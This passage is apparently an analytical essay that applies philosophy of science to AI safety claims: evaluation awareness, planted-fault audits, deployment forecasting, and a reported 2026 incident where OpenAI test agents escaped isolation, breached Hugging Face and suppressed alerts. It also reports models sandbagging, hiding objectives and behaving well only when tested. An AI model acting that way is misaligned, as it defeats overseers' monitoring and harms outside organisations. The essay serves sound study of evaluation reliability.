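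Mayo also uses base rates to argue against the Bayesians. In her version of the disease example, 1 woman in 2,000 has breast cancer. The screening test almost always detects it, but also gives an abnormal result for 1 per cent of healthy women. A woman with an abnormal result therefore still has about a 95 per cent chance of being healthy. Mayo objects that Howson's reasoning would treat the abnormal result as a good indication of health, when the purpose of screening was to avoid false reassurance. A Bayesian doctor could reply that a 5 per cent chance of cancer is enough reason for a second test. But Mayo's worry applies to safety testing, where a developer already confident in its model can explain away a bad result.

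The hospital has no base rate, because its chatbot wasn't drawn at random from a population of models in which a known share is safe. Any prior probability will therefore be somebody's judgement, but people who disagree about it can still agree on how often an unsafe model would pass the test. Mayo and Howson both need that number. For Mayo, the test is severe only if the number is small, and for a Bayesian such as Howson, it is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Mayo (2025) traces much of their wider dispute to whether a method's error rates should still matter after the data have been collected. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence on either view, because it makes an unsafe model more likely to pass.

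### How recognition limits the evidence

Suppose that an unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well throughout with probability d. Otherwise it fails each trial independently at rate q. The probability that it passes n trials is:

P(pass | unsafe) = d + (1 − d)(1 − q)^n

If a safe model always passes, this is also the likelihood ratio. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but d stays the same, so the ratio never falls below d. If safe models sometimes fail, the ratio for a clean record is higher.

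If d = 0.2 and the prior probability that the model is unsafe is 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), the posterior odds can never fall below 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.022. No number of clean trials can therefore bring the probability that the model is unsafe below about 2.2 per cent. The table gives this probability for several values of d, starting from the same 10 per cent and assuming that an unsafe model that doesn't recognise the test fails 1 trial in 100.

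| d | After 100 clean trials | After 300 | After 1,000 | With no limit on trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In Mayo's terms, an unsafe model will fail the test with a probability of at most 1 − d. No number of trials can bring its chance of passing below 5 per cent unless d is below 0.05.

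The limit depends on the assumption that the model recognises either the whole test or none of it. If it recognised each trial independently with probability d, it would fail each trial at a rate of q(1 − d). With q = 0.01 and d = 0.2, that rate is 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The tester would then need 373 clean trials instead of 299 to rule out q = 0.01 at the usual 5 per cent level, and the limit would disappear. Recognition therefore weakens the evidence most when all the trials share a telltale feature, such as an unrealistic style of writing. Real test suites probably lie between the two cases.

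Evaluators can measure how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but that rate is not d. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. Also, d is a probability for unsafe models only, so if the model under test is safe, its awareness doesn't show what an unsafe one would have done.

### What evaluators have observed

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. In September 2025 it published a study with OpenAI that put models into artificial situations designed to bring out early signs of scheming, and tried a training method to reduce it. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, the method can significantly reduce scheming but does not eliminate it, and the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates the results. The training may have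 made the models less inclined to scheme, or more inclined to behave well when they notice a test.

Apollo Research has since summarised its findings for several system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In February 2026, it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes what seems to be the same case, in which an outside evaluator declined because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable. In May, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In July, it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. This finding would be much less reassuring if the comparison models also recognised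 the tests.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one set of tests in more detail. The researchers looked for sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. They told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it work such as producing training data or choosing a monitoring system. The work would change or monitor an AI model, sometimes the tested model itself. Each task offered chances to do the job badly on purpose. Another model played the users and made up the results of the commands that the tested model ran.

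Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, though they could not completely rule it out. An automated judge flagged a few transcripts, but people who reviewed a subset of these considered every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for a choice that wasn't the best one. Some of these choices could still have been sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also frequently refused to do the research, often objecting to its aim. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it leaves the model no chance to sabotage the task secretly, so these trials add little to the evidence.

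The institute measured awareness by counting how often the models mentioned a possible test unprompted, and by asking them directly to tell tests from real use. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7 per cent of cases when it answered without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1 per cent when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. These counts include passing and hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not see its reasoning, so it may still have suspected one.

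For the direct questions, the institute's staff supplied records of their ordinary work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They also ran similar tasks through the simulation. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were higher than in the ordinary work. Souly and colleagues conclude that they have mostly dealt with suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, but not with suspicion caused by the task itself.

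They offer a partial defence. If models met the same high-stakes tasks in real use, the tasks would make them suspicious there too, and they would presumably behave as they had in the test. This is a good argument about tasks that companies already give to models, but many of the risks that worry evaluators arise only in tasks that companies probably do not give them yet.

The institute lists other limits, including that it tested only some scenarios and one kind of risk, and that a model might sabotage research only when very confident that nobody would catch it. It calls its results "some evidence" against a tendency to sabotage, which seems right. The results make it less likely that these models sabotage research readily, but they are little evidence about whether a model would wait for a chance to do so undetected.

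A model may recognise a test without acting differently because of it, and the evidence on how often recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that telling models they were in an alignment test changed their judgements about war. The study covered 20 model endpoints, chosen for variety rather than at random, so its results don't show how common the effect is among models in general. Telling a model that it is being tested is also a much stronger cue than most real tests give.

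Several other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they did and did not believe that their developers were watching. Only five models showed a difference of more than 1 per cent. The review also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that openly mentioning a test has limited effect on what models do. The experiments in that review were all in English.

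These studies suggest that d may be small for many current models. But they mostly measure average changes across ordinary models, whereas d concerns a model that would hide unsafe behavior. The average could be close to zero even if a few models changed their behavior completely.

### Two models with one test record

Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (February 2026) gives a formal argument that no test of behaviour can distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when tested. He illustrates it with a simulated ten-by-ten grid in which an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use.

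Santos-Grueiro compares three agents. One avoids lava whatever the layout. Another uses the guardrails to find its way and falls in when they are missing. A third has the goal of finishing quickly and takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. All three cross safely on the test layouts, so their test records are identical. Only the third agent's goal gives it a reason to behave differently outside the test, but the second is just as unsafe. A model can therefore pass a test and still be unsafe in real use without deceiving anybody.

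The theorem behind this makes three assumptions. The evaluator sees only a finite set of situations. The models under consideration may respond to clues about whether they are being tested. At least two of these models behave identically in every situation the evaluator sees but differently elsewhere. The evaluator therefore cannot tell those two apart.

The first assumption is always true. The second is plausible, and Santos-Grueiro supports it by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its prompt plainly signals a test and to behave differently when the signal is less direct. He used ordinary training methods, so a model needs no exceptional abilities to behave this way. But he trained the behavior deliberately, so his experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it by accident.

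The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two models agree on everything the evaluator sees, the evaluator cannot distinguish them, whether or not either model can recognise a test. The same is true of every finite test of anything. A bridge that has carried every lorry so far might collapse under the next green one, and no record of past lorries rules this out. Engineers ignore this possibility because they know of no way that a lorry's colour could affect a bridge. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a model a way to behave differently in tests, and training that rewards good behaviour under observation might give it a reason to do so.

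The theorem therefore shows that the rival model is possible, but not how probable it is. The likelihood ratio between Santos-Grueiro's two models is exactly 1, so testing never changes the odds between them. The hospital's question is broader, because a test would reveal most of the ways its chatbot could be unsafe. In the formula, d is the share of the probability of being unsafe that comes from models that behave well throughout the test. The theorem shows that d cannot be zero unless the hospital has already ruled such models out, but d could be a half or one in a million. Santos-Grueiro says that behavioural tests remain informative, and limits his conclusion to what they can establish alone.

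In July 2026, Apollo Research observed that visible misbehaviour was falling in the newest models, and it described the same two hypotheses. The models might be becoming aligned, or they might be getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. Apollo also reported that the reinforcement learning used in commercial training increases this reward-seeking. That makes the second hypothesis more credible, though a model can seek reward without being dangerous in use.

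Santos-Grueiro also shows how more realistic tests would help. If a model's inputs reveal nothing about whether it is in a test, it cannot behave differently there. More generally:

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest possible difference between the probability of a behavior in tests and its probability in use. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between the model's input, Z, and the regime, R, which is either testing or use. It measures how much the input reveals about whether the model is being tested, and it is zero when the input reveals nothing.

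A simpler version uses how accurately one can guess from the model's inputs whether it is being tested. If tests and real use are equally common, and the best possible guess is right a fraction a of the time, then V is at most 2a − 1. An accuracy of 62 per cent would allow a difference of up to 24 percentage points between tests and real use. (The institute's figure of 62 per cent came from comparing pairs of transcripts, so it doesn't convert exactly.) For the hospital's claim of fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 100,000, a difference of even 1 in 100,000 would matter. Ruling that out this way would require showing that the accuracy is no higher than 50.0005 per cent, which no experiment is likely to do.

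If the hospital tests its chatbot on an unmarked random sample of pharmacists' real questions, the questions contain no clue that they are a test. But an evaluator has no such sample for testing whether a model would sabotage its own replacement.

### Planting faults to check the auditors

Evaluators can also run a test on positive controls, which here are models with deliberately planted faults, to estimate how often it misses an unsafe model. Mayo recommends simulating errors in this way to learn what they look like. For example, after an antibiotic capsule stuck in her throat, she watched another one dissolve in a glass of water and worked out how the first had probably caused an ulcer.

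In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether AI audits could uncover a model's hidden objective, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts. One team trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting known flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, which did not know the objective, then audited the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data. Several teams identified the objective, but they relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the one team without that access failed.

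This is evidence that skilled auditors can find a fault that a model conceals, and that a clean report from auditors with less access may be much less reliable. But it covers only one planted fault and one unsuccessful team, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise larger and repeatable in *AuditBench* by releasing 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then built an automated investigator to find these behaviours and compared the tools it could use. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under audit.

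Even a perfect score on such a collection would leave a lot of uncertainty. If auditors found all 14 kinds of behaviour, and each counted as an independent trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share they miss would be about 19 per cent. If d equalled that bound, a clean audit would lower the chance that a model is unsafe from 10 per cent to 2.1 per cent. If all 56 models counted as independent trials, the bound would be about 5 per cent, but models with the same hidden behaviour probably aren't independent. To get the bound down to 1 per cent, auditors would have to be tested on 299 independent faults and find them all.

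The calculation also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones. *AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt this, because auditors' success varied greatly with how the developers had planted the behaviour. Auditors detected behaviour learned from artificial documents more easily than behaviour learned from demonstrations. Additional training to stop the model from confessing made the behaviour even harder to find. If two ways of planting the same fault give different detection rates, a fault that arose by accident during ordinary training could have yet another rate.

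Natural faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Planting a fault through a short burst of extra training may leave traces that auditors learn to look for, while a fault that developed with the rest of the model might leave none. On the other hand, people who plant faults train their models to hide them, and many natural faults may not be hidden. Auditors may also search longer when they know there is something to find. To correct for this, the organisers would have to include models with no planted fault and record how often auditors report one anyway.

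Planted faults also don't show whether an auditor can catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, unless the organisers plant that behaviour. A model that refuses to admit to a secret loyalty may still act on it during a test, so catching that model is not evidence that the auditor would catch one that hides its faults during tests. A more relevant control would be a model trained to misbehave only when it saw no sign of a test, though the result would still depend on which signs its makers had chosen.

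Developers could give auditors a more realistic test by keeping models that went wrong by accident and not telling the auditors their history. Evaluators do find such faults. Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed on some tests and was strongly aware of being evaluated. But somebody would already have noticed every fault in such a collection, so auditors who found them all might still miss the kind that nobody has noticed yet.

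## Do successful predictions support a safety claim better than explanations made afterwards?

When testers find a fault in a model, the developer usually trains the model to correct it, then reruns the test. Suppose red-teamers find 300 prompts that make the hospital's chatbot endorse a dangerous combination of drugs. The vendor trains the chatbot on all 300, and it now answers every one safely. Most people would give this perfect score less credit than a perfect score on prompts that weren't used in training. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether this difference in credit is justified, and why.

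### The dispute over prediction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument to William Whewell, who thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. On one influential modern definition, a theory accommodates a result if its author used the result to build it. Otherwise it predicts the result, even if people already knew about it. By this definition, general relativity predicted an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about, because Einstein did not use the oddity to construct the theory.

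John Maynard Keynes thought that it makes no difference whether a hypothesis is proposed before or after the data are seen. In his view, someone who proposes a hypothesis beforehand usually has some other reason for it, and that reason provides the extra support. If the hypothesis was only a guess, making it early adds nothing. Howson, the Bayesian who objected to Mayo's severe tests, gave an example in which data clearly support a claim that was based on them. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn. The hospital reasons in the same way if it sees 520 clean answers to randomly chosen questions and only then claims a failure rate below 0.57 per cent.

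Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core that its supporters keep throughout, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when facts conflict with the programme. Lakatos accepted such adjustments. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if the new versions only explain facts already known.

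John Worrall's rule is that evidence used to build a theory cannot also support it, though his later work makes this more precise. A theory usually has a core idea that leaves some values open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from sodium. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. If light is a wave, the fringes support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength. But they don't support the idea that light is a wave, because the physicist chose the wavelength to fit them. If the physicist then uses that wavelength to predict the pattern from a single slit, and the prediction is correct, the result supports the idea that light is a wave.

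Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them too closely has fitted some of the errors too, and will do worse on new data. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model as:

log(probability of the data under the model's best fit) − k

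Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. If scientists can calculate this score for two theories, it doesn't matter which theory came before the data. If they cannot, a successful prediction is useful evidence that the theorist did not overfit.

Subtracting k, the number of adjustable weights, is not a useful correction for overfitting in large neural networks. A network may have billions of weights, so the subtraction would give every such network a poor score, including those that do well on new data. Nobody can tell from the weights how far training has overfitted, so the developer has to test the network on new data.

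### Training on the failures

The vendor's 300 repaired prompts are like the sodium fringes, because training adjusted the chatbot's weights until it answered them correctly. Passing therefore shows that the chatbot is now safe on these prompts. It supports a wider claim only if we have a separate reason to think the chatbot learned something general about dangerous combinations, not just 300 particular answers.

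Suppose the red-teamers had found 400 prompts, and the vendor had set aside 100 at random before training on the rest. Either the training generalised and the chatbot never fails on prompts of this kind, or the training only partly worked and the chatbot still fails on 5 per cent of the prompts it was not trained on.

| Result | Probability if training partly worked | Probability if it generalised | Likelihood ratio |
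|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all 300 training prompts | about 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Passes all 100 held-out prompts | 0.95^100 = 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 |

If the hospital initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, the results on the 300 training prompts would not change that estimate. The results on the 100 held-out prompts would reduce the chance that the repair only partly worked from 50 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

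A held-out set loses its value once the vendor uses it to make decisions. If the chatbot fails on six of the 100 prompts, and the vendor trains on those six and reports a score of 100, it has accommodated those prompts too. Even without training on the held-out prompts, the vendor might use them to choose which of 20 versions to release. If each version has a true failure rate of 5 per cent and failures are independent, the chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is about 11 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a single version.

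The held-out prompts also came from the same red-teamers as the others. The philosopher Mario Alai gives a successful prediction more weight when the result was unlikely beforehand and when it differs in kind from the data used to build the theory. By that standard, the vendor would do better to get its held-out prompts from a second team that had not seen the first team's work.

### Forecasts and what happened

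Patrick Maher uses coin tosses to show why a record of good forecasts is valuable. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the next. Another writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 are right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction of the last toss more, because that person must have a reliable method. A developer that correctly forecasts how its models will behave, release after release, gives people the same kind of reason to trust its next forecast.

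In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal 999 times might get a harmful answer on the next attempt. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer on any one attempt the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A tester who measures p can learn something even from prompts that have never produced a harmful answer.

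They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). For the worst prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies log p by two-thirds, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a p of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

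Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

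The "deployments" in this study were larger samples of the same machine-written prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when users ask new kinds of questions or attackers adapt to the model. So the results are good evidence that the method can extrapolate from few prompts to many, but not that it can forecast what real users will encounter.

OpenAI has forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. The rate of each kind is the forecast. After release,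 OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations.

Simulating deployment also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and almost all conventional tests.

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But 40 of the forecasts were reconstructed after OpenAI had released the models. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next.

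A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than repeating GPT-5.2's rates would. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66), so the data did not support the hypothesis. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer most needs to know about changes this large.

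They also compared the simulation with a method OpenAI already used, which tests new models on prompts that caused trouble before. Among categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes, and the older method predicted 7. Only four of the 13 changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and the older method got two.

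The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team improved the simulator and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. If so, the April forecasts were still predictions, because nobody used the outcomes to make them. Readers have to take the team's word for this, but not for the March forecasts, which were filed before any outcomes existed.

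The March forecasts did not beat the older method by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13), but the April ones did (p = 0.006). The team then found a mistake in its calculation of the older method's forecasts, and correcting it raised the April p-value to 0.047. The team had already seen the outcomes when it made the correction, so the paper says not to call the new result confirmatory. OpenAI's announcement calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the correction.

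*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that explanations made afterwards have an advantage over predictions, because data collected before a hypothesis existed are less likely to have been manipulated to fit it. A company that has published a forecast, by contrast, has a motive to judge the outcome generously. In this case the team corrected an error that had favoured its own method, which is reassuring, but OpenAI was still judging its own forecasts.

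The hospital could use the same method by running last month's questions through each new version of its chatbot before accepting the update. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The hospital's limit of 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 is just above this rate. The method is of little use for a catastrophe that might happen once in ten million conversations.

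### What the Hugging Face incident refuted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities. The models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and most of the activity came from an internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

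OpenAI wrote this description of the controls after they had failed, and it gives no expected failure rate. But a company that tests hacking abilities with reduced safeguards is relying on a claim that its controls will contain the models, even if it doesn't publish that claim. The claim that these controls would keep these models off the internet was false, as was any claim that the models were unable to break into a real company's systems.

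The incident also counts against the claim that the models would attack only authorised targets, at least when their safeguards are reduced. OpenAI says their actions were misaligned with the goals of the tasks it gave them. The incident is much weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells, which have different safeguards and do different work. It also does not refute Apollo Research's July finding on GPT-5.6 Sol's risk of scheming, because that finding only compared Sol with other models, which might have done the same in this test.

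Claims about monitoring need more care. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. The tool detected the problem, but the claim that people would act on such a warning in time failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their outside analysis did not cover this episode.

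California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It said it had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

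No court has ruled on these allegations, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Calling an event foreseeable after it has happened is a kind of accommodation, because people now know which warnings to look for. Documents from before July would be better evidence, especially if somebody had predicted that this environment would not contain these models. The June alert came before the July test, but it concerned movement inside OpenAI's network. According to the complaint, OpenAI models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If this is true and OpenAI knew about it before the July test, it had a clear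 precedent, but if OpenAI found out only later, the incident is weak evidence of what it could have foreseen.

### When to accept that the test was misconfigured

A developer whose prediction fails can often blame the test. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to get a prediction from it. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not attack outsiders, and assumes it set up the test correctly. If the model attacks an outsider during the test, the claim, the assumption or both must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

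People can reasonably disagree about whether the model or the setup is to blame for an attack. Suppose the developer was 90 per cent sure of its model and 60 per cent sure of the setup. If the two are independent, and an attack happens if, and only if, at least one is at fault, the probability of an attack was 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.46. After an attack, the probability that the model is at fault rises from 10 per cent to 0.1/0.46, or 22 per cent, while the probability that the setup is at fault rises from 40 to 87 per cent. A critic who had the same confidence in the setup but only 50 per cent confidence in the model would now put the probability that the model is at fault at 71 per cent. The developer and the critic can settle the matter only by checking the setup separately.

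Scientists are sometimes right to blame their equipment when a result contradicts a prediction. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to see whether its gravity bent starlight as much as Einstein had predicted. Two results agreed with his prediction and a third did not. The astronomers discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because the claim that the mirror had spoiled the result had passed a severe test, although the historical details are disputed.

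Defenders of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning substances give off phlogiston, gave a worse excuse. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, the defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Popper called a change like this to a theory ad hoc if nobody could test it independently of the problem it was meant to solve.

"The test was misconfigured" could be like the damaged mirror or like negative weight. It is testable if the developer says which setting was wrong and what else should follow. Investigators can look for the open connection in the configuration files and network logs. If the explanation is that the model mistook real systems for part of the exercise, the developer can run the same model again, with the same reduced safeguards, and offer it decoys that clearly appear to belong to somebody else. If the explanation is right, the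 model should leave them alone. Stronger containment would not test this explanation, because a model that can't get out may still be trying to.

The explanation merely protects the claim from refutation if the escape is the only evidence of a misconfiguration, or if the developer would call any environment misconfigured once a model had escaped from it. Even with good evidence of a misconfiguration, the developer cannot use this explanation to defend a claim about containment, because the configuration is part of the containment system and a wrong setting that lets the model out is a containment failure.

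OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the July incident as unsafe. Others could check this by running the recorded activity through the guardrails as they stood before July, along with ordinary activity to count false alarms. If the test used guardrails that OpenAI had adjusted since then, a success would only be an accommodation. Detection alone would not have been enough, as the June alert showed.

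Williams and colleagues handled a failed forecast more convincingly. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. They suspected that the simulator had caused the error. If so, GPT-5.4 should also behave differently in the simulator when it continued conversations from its own real traffic, and it did. They estimated that with a perfect simulator their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause, so equally large errors in the next forecasts would count against their explanation.

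Lakatos's distinction becomes useful when there are several failures. OpenAI has promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. If OpenAI predicts that these will hold against more capable models, and they do, its approach to containment is progressive. If escapes keep surprising OpenAI, and it explains each one and makes repairs only afterwards, the approach is degenerating. According to a statement by Bonta reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This counts against the new controls only if they were in place when it happened.

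Readers need dates to make such judgements. OpenAI revised parts of its account of the July incident as it learned more. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this is fine if each correction is dated. If OpenAI changed its account without saying so, readers couldn't tell what it had believed before.

### Writing the claim down in advance

The hospital's vendor would have to say in advance what result would make it withdraw its claim, or the claim would not risk refutation. Suppose that pharmacists ask 300,000 questions between January and June, and that somebody checks every answer. A chatbot that fails at the permitted rate of 1 in 100,000 will give three dangerous answers on average, and seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time. The vendor could therefore agree that seven dangerous answers would refute its claim. A chatbot that fails at five times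 the permitted rate will almost certainly give at least seven. The vendor should also disclose that a chatbot failing at twice the permitted rate has only a 39 per cent chance of doing so.

The vendor should also record the previous version's failure rate, so that it cannot take credit for predicting that nothing would change. It should fix the rules for marking an answer as dangerous and say who will apply them. Because of Duhem's problem, it should also list its assumptions and explain how someone could check each one without knowing the outcome. For example, it might assume that pharmacists will ask the same kinds of question as last year, and agree to compare a sample from each year. If the chatbot then fails, the vendor can blame a change in the questions only if the comparison finds one.

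Williams and colleagues set a good example with one of their registered hypotheses, which stated that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of roughly 700,000 replies, and they agreed in advance not to claim success if they found any new type ten times or more. They found none. They also stated their main assumption, that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times. Their evidence for this is thin, because they checked only that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour they already knew about.

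Before testing a model's hacking abilities, a developer could write down that no connection from the test network will reach the outside world, and that a single such connection would refute the claim, whatever the cause. It could make a separate claim that the model will leave decoys alone. If the details are too sensitive to publish, it could leave a dated copy with somebody outside the company. It would also need a claim about its own staff, such as that they will stop the test within ten minutes of any alert about agents moving through the network. If OpenAI had made that claim, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would have refuted it weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

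## Does one theory that explains many behaviours make a safety claim more credible?

A vendor can register a forecast for every behaviour it has thought of, but pharmacists will use the hospital's chatbot in situations nobody anticipated. A theory of why the chatbot behaves well might cover those situations too. Scientists often prefer a theory that explains many different facts with the same few principles. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the theory more likely to be true or only more useful.

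### Fewer facts, fewer arguments

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps people understand the world by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena" they have to accept without explanation. One of his examples was the kinetic theory of gases. Scientists once had to accept as separate facts how a gas's pressure depends on its volume and how fast different gases leak through a small hole. Both follow from the assumption that a gas consists of molecules obeying Newton's laws of motion.

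Philip Kitcher measured unification by counting arguments rather than facts. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) summarises his view that a theory unifies when scientists can apply the same stringent pattern of argument repeatedly. Darwinians, for example, use natural selection to explain fossils, shrunken organs and the similar limbs of different species. A pattern is stringent if it restricts what anyone can derive from it. Without that condition, "it happened because God willed it" would unify everything. "The chatbot answered well because it is aligned" has the same fault, unless somebody specifies which answers an aligned chatbot would not give.

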